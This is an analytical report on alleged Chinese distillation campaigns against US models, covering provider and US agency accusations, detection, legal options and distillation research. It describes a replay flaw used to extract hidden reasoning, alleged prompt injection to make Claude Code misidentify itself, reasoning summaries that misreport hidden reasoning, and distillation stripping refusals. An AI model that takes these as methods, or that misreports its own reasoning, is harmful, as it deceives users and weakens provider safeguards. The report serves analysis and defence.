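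OpenAI followed on September 30 with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes a campaign that began at low volume on July 1. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and later found related prompts from more than 15,000 users. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the campaign by July 28.

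OpenAI counted 16,000 requests that fitted one extraction pattern over two days, so its figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's millions. These requests were attempts and did not necessarily succeed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI's post gives no success rate and doesn't name the models involved.

The operators used a replay flaw rather than breaking OpenAI's encryption. Encrypted reasoning from one session still worked in another, where a model could be induced to reveal it. OpenAI has closed a route that let someone do this with another user's reasoning. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek used the same type of flaw against Claude. Outside researchers independently demonstrated a version of the flaw against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and reported it to all three.

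The newest allegation has the weakest evidence. The Information reported in October, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models after Anthropic tightened its defences. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that no public technical records support this.

The same article reports Anthropic's early estimate that its new safeguards cut the amount of data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%. Anthropic can only measure the campaigns it detects, so the measured amount would also fall if some distillers had become better at hiding.

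### How a campaign gets access

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A lab that wants Claude's outputs can get them through a transfer station, a reseller's proxy that passes requests to a model provider and hides who sent them. The requests seem to come from the reseller's accounts.

According to Anthropic, these services create thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. Some also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. They spread requests over many accounts, so banning one barely interrupts the service. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

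In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned about Chinese distillers in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory. It describes similar access through cloud providers and aggregators, which offer several companies' models over one connection and can obscure who the user is. It also describes pooled accounts, which are premium subscriptions that a firm buys in bulk and teams of developers share to save money.

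When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Some accounts in that pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account in such a network can't be attributed to one firm just because that firm has used it.

A lab may be able to distill a model without contacting its provider, because transfer stations often save their customers' exchanges and some sell them. Anthropic reports that SenseTime trained on transcripts it had bought from data vendors. Banning accounts can stop new collection, but it can't retrieve transcripts that a reseller has already sold.

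### The signals providers look for

The main sign of a distillation campaign is coordination between accounts. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic found accounts with identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It also compares network addresses and request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt.

Repeated prompts are another clue. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any customer might write that, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are much harder to explain as ordinary use.

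NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look mainly for unusual account activity, such as usage out of proportion to a subscription, new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and volumes that only a large company would normally need. They also want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare records, because a campaign blocked by one can move to another.

Volume per account is a poor signal of distillation by itself. On Alibaba's busiest day, the accounts averaged about 860 exchanges each. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 a day, and those in Moonshot's relay network averaged about six. At the peak of the campaign OpenAI described, the average was two extraction requests per user per day. A threshold low enough to catch Moonshot's accounts would also catch many ordinary programmers.

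Innocent users can also produce several of the other signals. A retailer that uses Claude to answer customers' emails sends the same instructions with every request, works at high volume all day and may spread the load over several API keys. A benchmark team sends thousands of similar questions about one skill and switches to a new model on the day it comes out, as MiniMax did. A company that collects Claude's answers to train a spam filter stores prompts and replies in much the same way as a distiller. Whether it has broken the provider's terms depends on how it uses that data.

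Security researchers can look even more suspicious. The team that demonstrated the replay flaw tested it in early July, and OpenAI dates the first activity in the hostile campaign to the first week of that month. The team's requests could have looked very similar to the campaign's.

Fraudulent accounts don't establish distillation, though they make an innocent explanation less likely. Anthropic's September report also covers a Chinese operator of dating apps that used Claude to impersonate people and deceive the apps' users. Most of its accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, and it generated about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, nearly six times the number Anthropic attributes to Xiaomi over 20 days. Someone in China who only wants a coding assistant may use the same resellers.

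Stricter detection can therefore make models harder for customers to use. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) said that providers had had mixed success preventing misuse and had to weigh prevention against easy access. Safeguards have also interfered with benchmark tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked some test prompts or sent them to a weaker model, and that this happened with every prompt in one benchmark. Anthropic built safeguards into Fable 5 for several kinds of misuse, so its distillation filters may not have been responsible.

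### How strong the attributions are

To establish that a distillation campaign took place, a provider has to show that many accounts acted together, that a particular firm was behind them, and that the firm used the outputs for training. The public evidence is most convincing on coordination. Providers can easily observe shared payments and synchronised requests, and it's hard to think of an innocent reason for thousands of fraudulent accounts to behave alike.

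Connecting the accounts to a firm is harder. Anthropic used metadata to trace accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and found metadata that matched senior Moonshot staff. In some of the February cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But Anthropic hasn't published the metadata or explained how close the matches were. One match wouldn't prove that a company was running a project, because an employee might use Claude through a reseller for everyday programming. A match within a large coordinated campaign is much stronger evidence.

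OpenAI is more cautious. It attributes a "core cluster" of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot but says it doesn't know whether all the operators belonged to one group. It hasn't disclosed how many of the 15,000 users were in that cluster. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

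The case against Moonshot is still probably the best supported, because two companies with separate logs accuse it of using the same technique in the same summer. The two companies aren't fully independent sources, since US labs share intelligence about these campaigns and compete with the firms they accuse.

The evidence of training is strongest where a lab used Claude to carry it out. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic could see the purpose in the requests and wouldn't have to infer it from their volume. Anthropic also says that transcripts Alibaba collected helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it knows which versions were trained on them.

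The September case against MiniMax is much weaker. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a transfer station through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. Because the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and no Chinese ones, Anthropic concludes that MiniMax probably built it to harvest exchanges. A simpler, commercial explanation is that customers in China don't need a proxy to buy Chinese models. The ownership of the service matters more, but Anthropic doesn't name the shell company or show how it traced the company to MiniMax.

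The same report gives domain names and a network address for the dating-app operation so that other companies can check their own systems, but it gives none for the distillation campaigns. Full disclosure could expose customers' data and help distillers avoid detection, but a provider could let an outside investigator examine the records privately, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research after the July break-in.

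Some evidence comes from outside the AI companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, they show Chinese firms and universities using US models' outputs to build training data for Qwen and other systems. This is strong evidence that the practice is common in China, but it doesn't confirm the number of fraudulent accounts or exchanges in any particular campaign.

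The accusers also have interests beyond protecting their products. Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that sceptical commentators online pointed to accusations about Anthropic's own data collection, such as a case over scraping Reddit. Anthropic had also settled a case over pirated books for $1.5 billion in September 2025. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not affect whether Anthropic's logs are accurate. A lawsuit could test the logs, because each side would have to produce evidence, but Anthropic had announced none against the three labs when Lichtenberg wrote.

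### What the rivals gained

Klein told Fox News that Anthropic could not precisely quantify how much the three labs had improved their models, but he called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" and said the company could be confident that the labs "distilled us at scale". Anthropic went further in its own post, saying that the labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from US models. Without a measurement of the gain, Anthropic can't make that judgement about its rivals' training from its logs alone.

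The amount of text was large enough to matter. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the February exchanges of Moonshot and MiniMax totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, developers of the open model Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of example answers at a similar stage of training. The article also warns that volume is a crude measure, since training on a teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse.

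### Replies from the accused firms

DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's February letter, according to Deccan Chronicle. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Fox News when it published its article about Anthropic's accusations. Anthropic's September report contains no response from any of the seven labs.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot issued its denial before either company's September report, so it was not responding to the later claims that it passed its customers' requests to Claude and extracted hidden reasoning.

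## The US government's advisory and the replies to it

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the companies' accusations in a joint advisory. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The White House had made a similar charge in an April memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), but the advisory is far more specific.

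| Company | Period | US models it allegedly used | Model it allegedly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | R1, V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others | Kimi K3, Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4 models, GPT-5 | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models, Claude Code | M2 |
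| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude 4.1 and 4.5 models, GPT-5 models | Step 4 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Not named |

(The Zhipu entry follows Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).)

The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. Scale alone can't establish this, just as it couldn't establish Anthropic's similar claim in February. US officials have also accused both DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on restricted Nvidia chips, which would be another explanation for the companies' progress.

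SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from a Washington think tank, takes the threat seriously but is more careful. It treats the companies' counts as allegations and acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains. Its chart of a combined benchmark index shows a gap between the best US and Chinese models of roughly 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points that November. The gap therefore widened while, according to the agencies, several of the six companies were distilling heavily, though the benchmark scores don't show whether it would have widened more without distillation.

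The agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered it. In US intelligence assessments, "likely" ordinarily means a probability of 55% to 80%, though the advisory doesn't state that it follows this standard. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed the distillation.

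### Dates that do not fit

The agencies say DeepSeek used the twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Public release dates rule out much of this. The table shows which listed models were available before each DeepSeek release.

| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed US models newly available by then |
|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly "GPT-4 Mini" |
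| Updated R1 | May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, two Gemini 2.5 previews, "GPT-4 Nano" |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

(OpenAI never sold models called GPT-4 Mini or GPT-4 Nano. The agencies probably mean GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini, and GPT-4.1 nano.)

At most three of the twelve models existed when DeepSeek released R1, and none of the three was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 was available by then and would have been the obvious teacher for R1, but it isn't one of the twelve.

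Later versions explain part of the problem. If "V3" covers the whole V3 family, DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for V3.1, though it would have had only two weeks, and either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on September 29, 2025, for V3.2. The agencies seem to use "M2" just as loosely, since MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and one of its alleged teachers, Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November. But this reading doesn't explain the period they give for DeepSeek, because nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic's circle of testers could have distilled GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. Most likely, the agencies merged evidence from different periods and gave it the wrong end date.

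Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may download and run that model without using a fake account or breaking a regional restriction, and the licence does not forbid training on its outputs. The model therefore doesn't belong in a list of malicious distillation unless Moonshot did something else that the agencies don't mention.

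These mistakes weaken the claim about R1 in particular, and they suggest that nobody checked the model lists closely. The other entries deserve less trust as a result, especially where no company has published anything to compare them with. The mistakes do not show that DeepSeek or Moonshot is innocent, and there is separate evidence of an early DeepSeek campaign. Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

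The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but they offer no estimate of their own. DeepSeek had already disclosed in its technical report that the figure covers only the final training run of the original V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments. People who quoted it as the full cost of the model were wrong.

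### Whether the agencies have evidence of their own

The advisory cites a source for DeepSeek's training cost but none for its lists of models. It doesn't give the number of requests for each company or explain how the agencies connected the requests to the six companies. "Millions" of requests could mean a few million or the roughly 190 million that Anthropic reported two days later.

Some of the advisory's material clearly comes from the companies. For example, Anthropic's February disclosure included MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours. SecureWorld notes that the agencies also rely on industry reports of large networks of fraudulent accounts.

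Other details in the advisory are new. The agencies name StepFun, which is in neither of Anthropic's lists of accused labs, but they don't name Xiaomi or SenseTime, which are in Anthropic's September list. They also say that MiniMax used prompt injection to try to make Claude Code believe it was a MiniMax product.

The gpt-oss-20b entry may be the best hint of a separate source. If Moonshot ran the model on its own computers, OpenAI would have no record of it, so the agencies must have learned of it some other way, perhaps from intercepted communications, an informant or something Moonshot published. But Moonshot could also have reached the model through an American cloud service, whose logs would show the requests.

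Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made a claim in July that suggests the same thing. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between different routes to US models, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A model provider would normally see only the requests that reached it. The US government plausibly knows more than the companies do, since intercepting foreign communications is a large part of the NSA's work. But the public can't treat the advisory as independent confirmation while the agencies withhold the basis for it. The agencies could have protected their sources and still said which claims rest on company data and how confident they are in each claim.

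The advisory repeats Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when Kratsios made the accusation, researchers objected that there was no evidence for it, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

Outsiders could check some of the evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that Claude's outputs got into K3's training data. It doesn't show which Claude model produced them or whether Moonshot collected them itself, because text by Claude is common online and resellers sell transcripts.

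### China's denial and countercharge

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless on September 9. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry describes distillation as a common and neutral technique and accuses Washington of using its security agencies to protect private companies. It also objects that US companies' terms of use impose unfair geographical restrictions. The statement does not address fake accounts or transfer stations, and most of it defends distillation in general, which the agencies had already accepted as legitimate.

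China's Foreign Ministry credited the country's progress to its own "self-reliance and strength". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot had denied in July that it created K3 through distillation.

The Commerce Ministry in turn accuses US companies of extensively distilling Chinese models. In at least one known case, the US company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its model Inkling, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use. Thinking Machines' use of K2.5 is therefore comparable to Moonshot's use of gpt-oss-20b,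 and neither is comparable to buying Claude's outputs through a reseller with fake accounts.

The agencies' treatment of xAI, a US company, is a better example of a double standard. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The agencies list xAI's Grok models among those that Chinese companies copied, but they have issued no comparable warning about xAI.

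Critics also point to how US labs obtained their own training data. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay authors about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books in a $1.5 billion settlement. The comparison is uncomfortable for Anthropic, but the authors had a defendant within reach of an American court and a copyright claim, both of which US labs so far lack. Copyright applies much better to copied books than to a model's outputs.

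### Four legal claims

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. US providers' terms generally forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's also exclude Chinese companies. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a reseller opened the accounts, the lab may never have accepted the terms, and a lab that bought old transcripts from a data vendor is even less likely to have done so. A provider that won would have to collect damages from a company whose assets are mostly in China.

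Copyright applies poorly to distillation because US law protects only works with a human author, which leaves most text written by a model unprotected. OpenAI and Anthropic have also generally assigned any rights they hold in outputs to the customer.

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps secret. A provider can hardly call an answer secret after selling it to a customer, but it could argue that its hidden reasoning is secret, or that millions of answers together reveal something no single answer does. A US appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), holding that scraping a database in bulk could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up individual entries. The provider's case would be stronger if the customer used false identities, because the federal statute counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret.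 Reverse engineering by itself is lawful. *Just Security* considers it an open question whether extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets.

The strongest claim may be computer misuse under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids access without authorisation. According to Just Security, the Act may fit better than trade-secret law because the campaigns used fraudulent credentials. The strength of the claim depends on how the distiller gained access. Using stolen API keys is close to an ordinary break-in. A paying customer who uses permitted access for a forbidden purpose is much harder to prosecute, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the Act does not cover people who misuse information they were entitled to obtain.

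No US provider appears to have sued any of the six companies over distillation by early December 2026. A suit would force the provider to disclose how it detects distillation campaigns, and it might never enforce a judgment it won. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies recommended in 2025 that Congress make it a crime to distil a model intentionally in violation of its terms of service. Such a law would remove much of the legal uncertainty, but it would also let private companies' terms determine what counts as a crime, and prosecutors would still have trouble bringing defendants in China to trial.

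### Sanctions

The US government can impose trade restrictions on weaker evidence than a court would require. Officials can put a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to it, if they have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it threatens US security or foreign policy interests. Just Security argues that the companies' disclosures already meet this standard for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. If the listings don't change their behaviour, it proposes that the president cut off their access to US cloud computing and eventually block their assets. It acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified "countermeasures" in its September statement.

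The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reports that a government committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but that the Commerce Department delayed the listing to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted in May that the White House's plan against distillation would worry Chinese labs.

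The measures that the US has taken so far mostly concern other conduct:

- Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, for helping to modernise China's military.
- The US has designated Alibaba a "Chinese military company". Alibaba is contesting the label, which it says has "no basis in fact or law", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.
- On November 24, 2026, the Commerce Department listed a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies affiliated with Megaspeed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) gives the reason as a risk that they would divert AI chips.
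- A November rule tightened controls on AI chips for data centres abroad, as described by Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

The chip measures could still hurt a company that distils, because it needs computing power to train on the model outputs it collects. But they would hurt it just as much if it stopped distilling, so they give it no reason to stop.

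### Altering answers without telling the customer

The agencies want providers to make distillation less rewarding as well as harder. According to Help Net Security, they say a provider that suspects distillation can shorten the model's reasoning, reach a correct answer by a different route or vary the model's style, so that the outputs make poorer training data. It can also move the customer to a weaker model without telling them. In confirmed cases, the agencies again advise altering answers without notice. They also suggest adding controlled noise to outputs, although this can make the model less accurate.

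The secrecy is meant to keep a distiller from learning that an account has been downgraded and switching to another. It also removes the usual way of correcting a mistake. A company that loses its account knows something is wrong and can complain, but one whose coding agent quietly gets worse may blame its own software, or pay for a strong model for months while receiving a weak one.

Mistakes could be common even with a good filter. Suppose a provider has 100,000 business customers, 100 of whom are distilling, and its filter catches 90% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 distillers and 999 innocent customers, so about 92% of the downgraded accounts would be innocent. If 10,000 were distilling, the innocent share would fall to about 9%. Providers haven't published the figures needed to tell which case is closer to reality.

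Altering the style of a correct answer seems acceptable on suspicion alone, because an innocent customer loses little. Secretly substituting a weaker model is harder to justify before the provider has confirmed that the customer is distilling its model. The provider could first ask the customer to verify its identity, which would warn a distiller but also let an honest company clear itself.

The agencies say providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. This protects only the evaluators a provider knows about. Some evaluators test through ordinary accounts because they want to see what the public gets, and a provider can easily mistake a benchmark run for distillation. If the provider downgrades them without telling them, they could publish scores for a weaker model under the stronger one's name.

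## Experiments on what distillation transfers and how it can be hindered

Researchers have distilled models themselves to measure what a student gains from a teacher's outputs and how much of that gain a defence removes.

### The two training objectives

A language model writes text one token at a time. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then draws one. Let p(w) be the teacher's probability for token w, and q(w) the student's. A developer who can see all the teacher's probabilities trains the student to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's:

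Σ p(w) · log [p(w) / q(w)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is zero only when the two distributions match. A developer who has only the text knows that the teacher drew token d, but not how likely the other tokens were. Training then minimises the sum of −log q(d) over the answer's tokens, which is the same as maximising the student's probability of writing the teacher's answer. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes both methods.

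With unlimited samples, training on the teacher's text and training on its probabilities would produce the same student, because the average of −log q(d) equals the divergence plus a quantity that depends only on the teacher. When samples are limited, the student learns more from the probabilities. Suppose the teacher would continue a line of code with one word 85% of the time and another 15%. A single reply that includes the probabilities shows both figures. From text alone, it takes about 200 replies to estimate the 15% to within five percentage points.

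API customers usually get only text. Many providers used to return token probabilities but restricted them because they help outsiders extract the model, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues explain in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026).

An agent's trace contains the teacher's thoughts and commands, along with the results its tools return. The student can read all of this but is normally trained to predict only the thoughts and commands, according to *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026). It therefore learns to respond to a tool's error messages but not to generate them.

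Providers also withhold most of the model's reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from commercial models and found that the displayed summaries were about a fifth as long as that reasoning and sometimes misreported it. A student model trained without the full reasoning gets the question and the answer but few of the steps between them.

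### From copying style to copying ability

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. The models learned to sound like ChatGPT, and human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse.

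Narrow imitation worked much better. Training on about 6,000 examples of one type of factual question brought a student model close to ChatGPT's performance on that type. Starting from a larger base model improved general ability far more than adding ChatGPT data did.

DeepSeek had much more success with written-out reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a set of 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. Roughly three-quarters were maths and code, and for reasoning problems DeepSeek kept only correct answers. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters trained on this set scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning instead of distillation scored 47.0%. Even a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, against 9.3% for GPT-4o.

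DeepSeek owned the teacher but trained the students on text alone, so a customer who could see R1's full reasoning could have done the same. The result is compatible with the 2023 findings because DeepSeek used nearly 30 times as many tokens as Gudibande and colleagues used in their largest experiment, started from better base models, and mainly tested the skills its data covered.

### Training on agent traces

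Anthropic says that several of the accused labs wanted Claude's skill at agentic coding. A model can improve at this skill with few examples. In *SWE-smith* (2025), training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 500 successful traces raised its score to 28.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and training it on 5,016 traces raised its score to 40.2%.

The choice of teacher affects how well the student performs. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, gave four teachers the same tasks and trained identical students on each teacher's successful traces. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work done through a shell. The last row comes from *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026), which used different tasks and kept failed traces too. Qwen3-32B scored 3.4% before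 training.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Traces | Qwen3-32B after training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 8,100 | 15.5% | Yang and colleagues |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8,100 | 19.5% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8,100 | 17.2% | Yang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 8,100 | 20.6% | Yang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, failed attempts only | 39.3% | 2,500 | 16.1% | Yang and colleagues |
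| MiniMax M2.7 | — | 10,680 | 29.6% | *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved the tasks best, but students trained on its solutions scored lowest. Yang and colleagues think DeepSeek-V3.2 was a better teacher because it more often looked at a file before changing or running it, which gave the student a procedure to copy. When they left the teacher's checking steps out of the training, the student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Some of that drop came from having less to train on, so they also compared leaving out equal numbers of relevant checks and random steps. The score fell by 3.4 points without the relevant checks and by 1.5 points without the random steps.

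The comparison used only tasks that all four teachers could solve. This excludes the hard tasks where a stronger teacher can help most, so the result doesn't show that Claude's traces are of little use to a rival.

More data brings diminishing returns. Yang and colleagues raised the student's score to 24.3% with 15,300 traces, while an earlier dataset of about 490,000 traces raised it to 27.4%. The 10,680 traces from MiniMax's model produced a higher score than either, so the choice of tasks seems to matter more than the number of traces.

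A trace can also be useful without being copied, because it records which files the agent read and changed. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team used these records in public traces to rebuild the agents' projects as 37,300 working environments, then had Qwen3.7-Max solve tasks in them. Training on about 32,000 checked solutions raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 11.9 points and worked far better than imitating the original traces. A lab with a strong model of its own could therefore use a rival's traces mainly as a source of realistic practice tasks.

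A model can improve by learning from a teacher no stronger than itself. *Tmax* (2026) got its best results from stronger teachers but also found large gains when a model trained on its own traces. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a teacher that solved 192 of 688 software tasks helped a student improve from 195 to 208. The student's training also included reinforcement learning, which may account for some of the gain. These results count against the US agencies' inference that distillation must be the core of Chinese labs' progress, because labs can get similar gains in other ways.

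### The alleged campaigns on the same scale

The table compares the alleged campaigns with the published experiments. The campaign sizes are based on Anthropic's counts of exchanges, at an assumed 2,000 tokens each. The last column gives each amount as a share of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V3, the base model for R1.

| Data | Samples or exchanges | Tokens | Share of V3's pretraining |
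|---|---|---|---|
| Largest set in the 2023 imitation study | — | 0.15 billion | 0.001% |
| R1's distillation set | 804,745 | 4.3 billion | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude, February report | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% |
| All three labs, February report | 16 million | 32 billion | 0.2% |
| Seven labs, September report | 190 million | 380 billion | 2.6% |

The February total is about 20 times R1's sample count and seven times its tokens. Its small share of pretraining is a poor guide to its effect, since R1's set was only 0.03% and changed its students dramatically. The assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange may also be too low. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000, which would make the February total roughly 1% to 3% of V3's pretraining.

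An exchange is also only part of a trace. If a typical agent task took 100 exchanges, MiniMax's 13 million would make about 130,000 traces, still 26 times as many as SWE-smith used.

The alleged campaigns were therefore large enough for substantial fine-tuning but far too small to replace pretraining. DeepSeek's February share is an exception, at less than a fifth of R1's sample count, though it could still have been useful for a narrow purpose such as grading answers. The comparison can't show whether the labs trained on the data or how much they gained. A lab whose model is already close to the teacher's level probably gains less from each trace than Qwen3-32B, which started from 3.4%.

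Some transfer happens without a distillation campaign. DeepSeek's R1 paper acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include these answers on purpose.

### Whether students lose safeguards

US developers warn that models distilled without permission may lack their teachers' safeguards. The easiest safeguard to test is a model's refusal of harmful requests. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) took models that already refused such requests and used distillation to train them on harmless tasks. The models got better at the tasks but also complied with more harmful requests. The prompt template, the fixed text around each training question, made this worse.

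The experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, so the effect could be larger or smaller in full-scale training. Automated judges scored the answers.

Training a student on its teacher's refusals doesn't necessarily make it safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini, and the students became less safe, although attacks on o1-mini succeeded only 3.1% of the time. Some of the refusals were long answers meant to be both harmless and helpful, which may have been hard for a small model to imitate safely. Distillation may also exaggerate a teacher's faults. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that students picked up their teachers' errors disproportionately.

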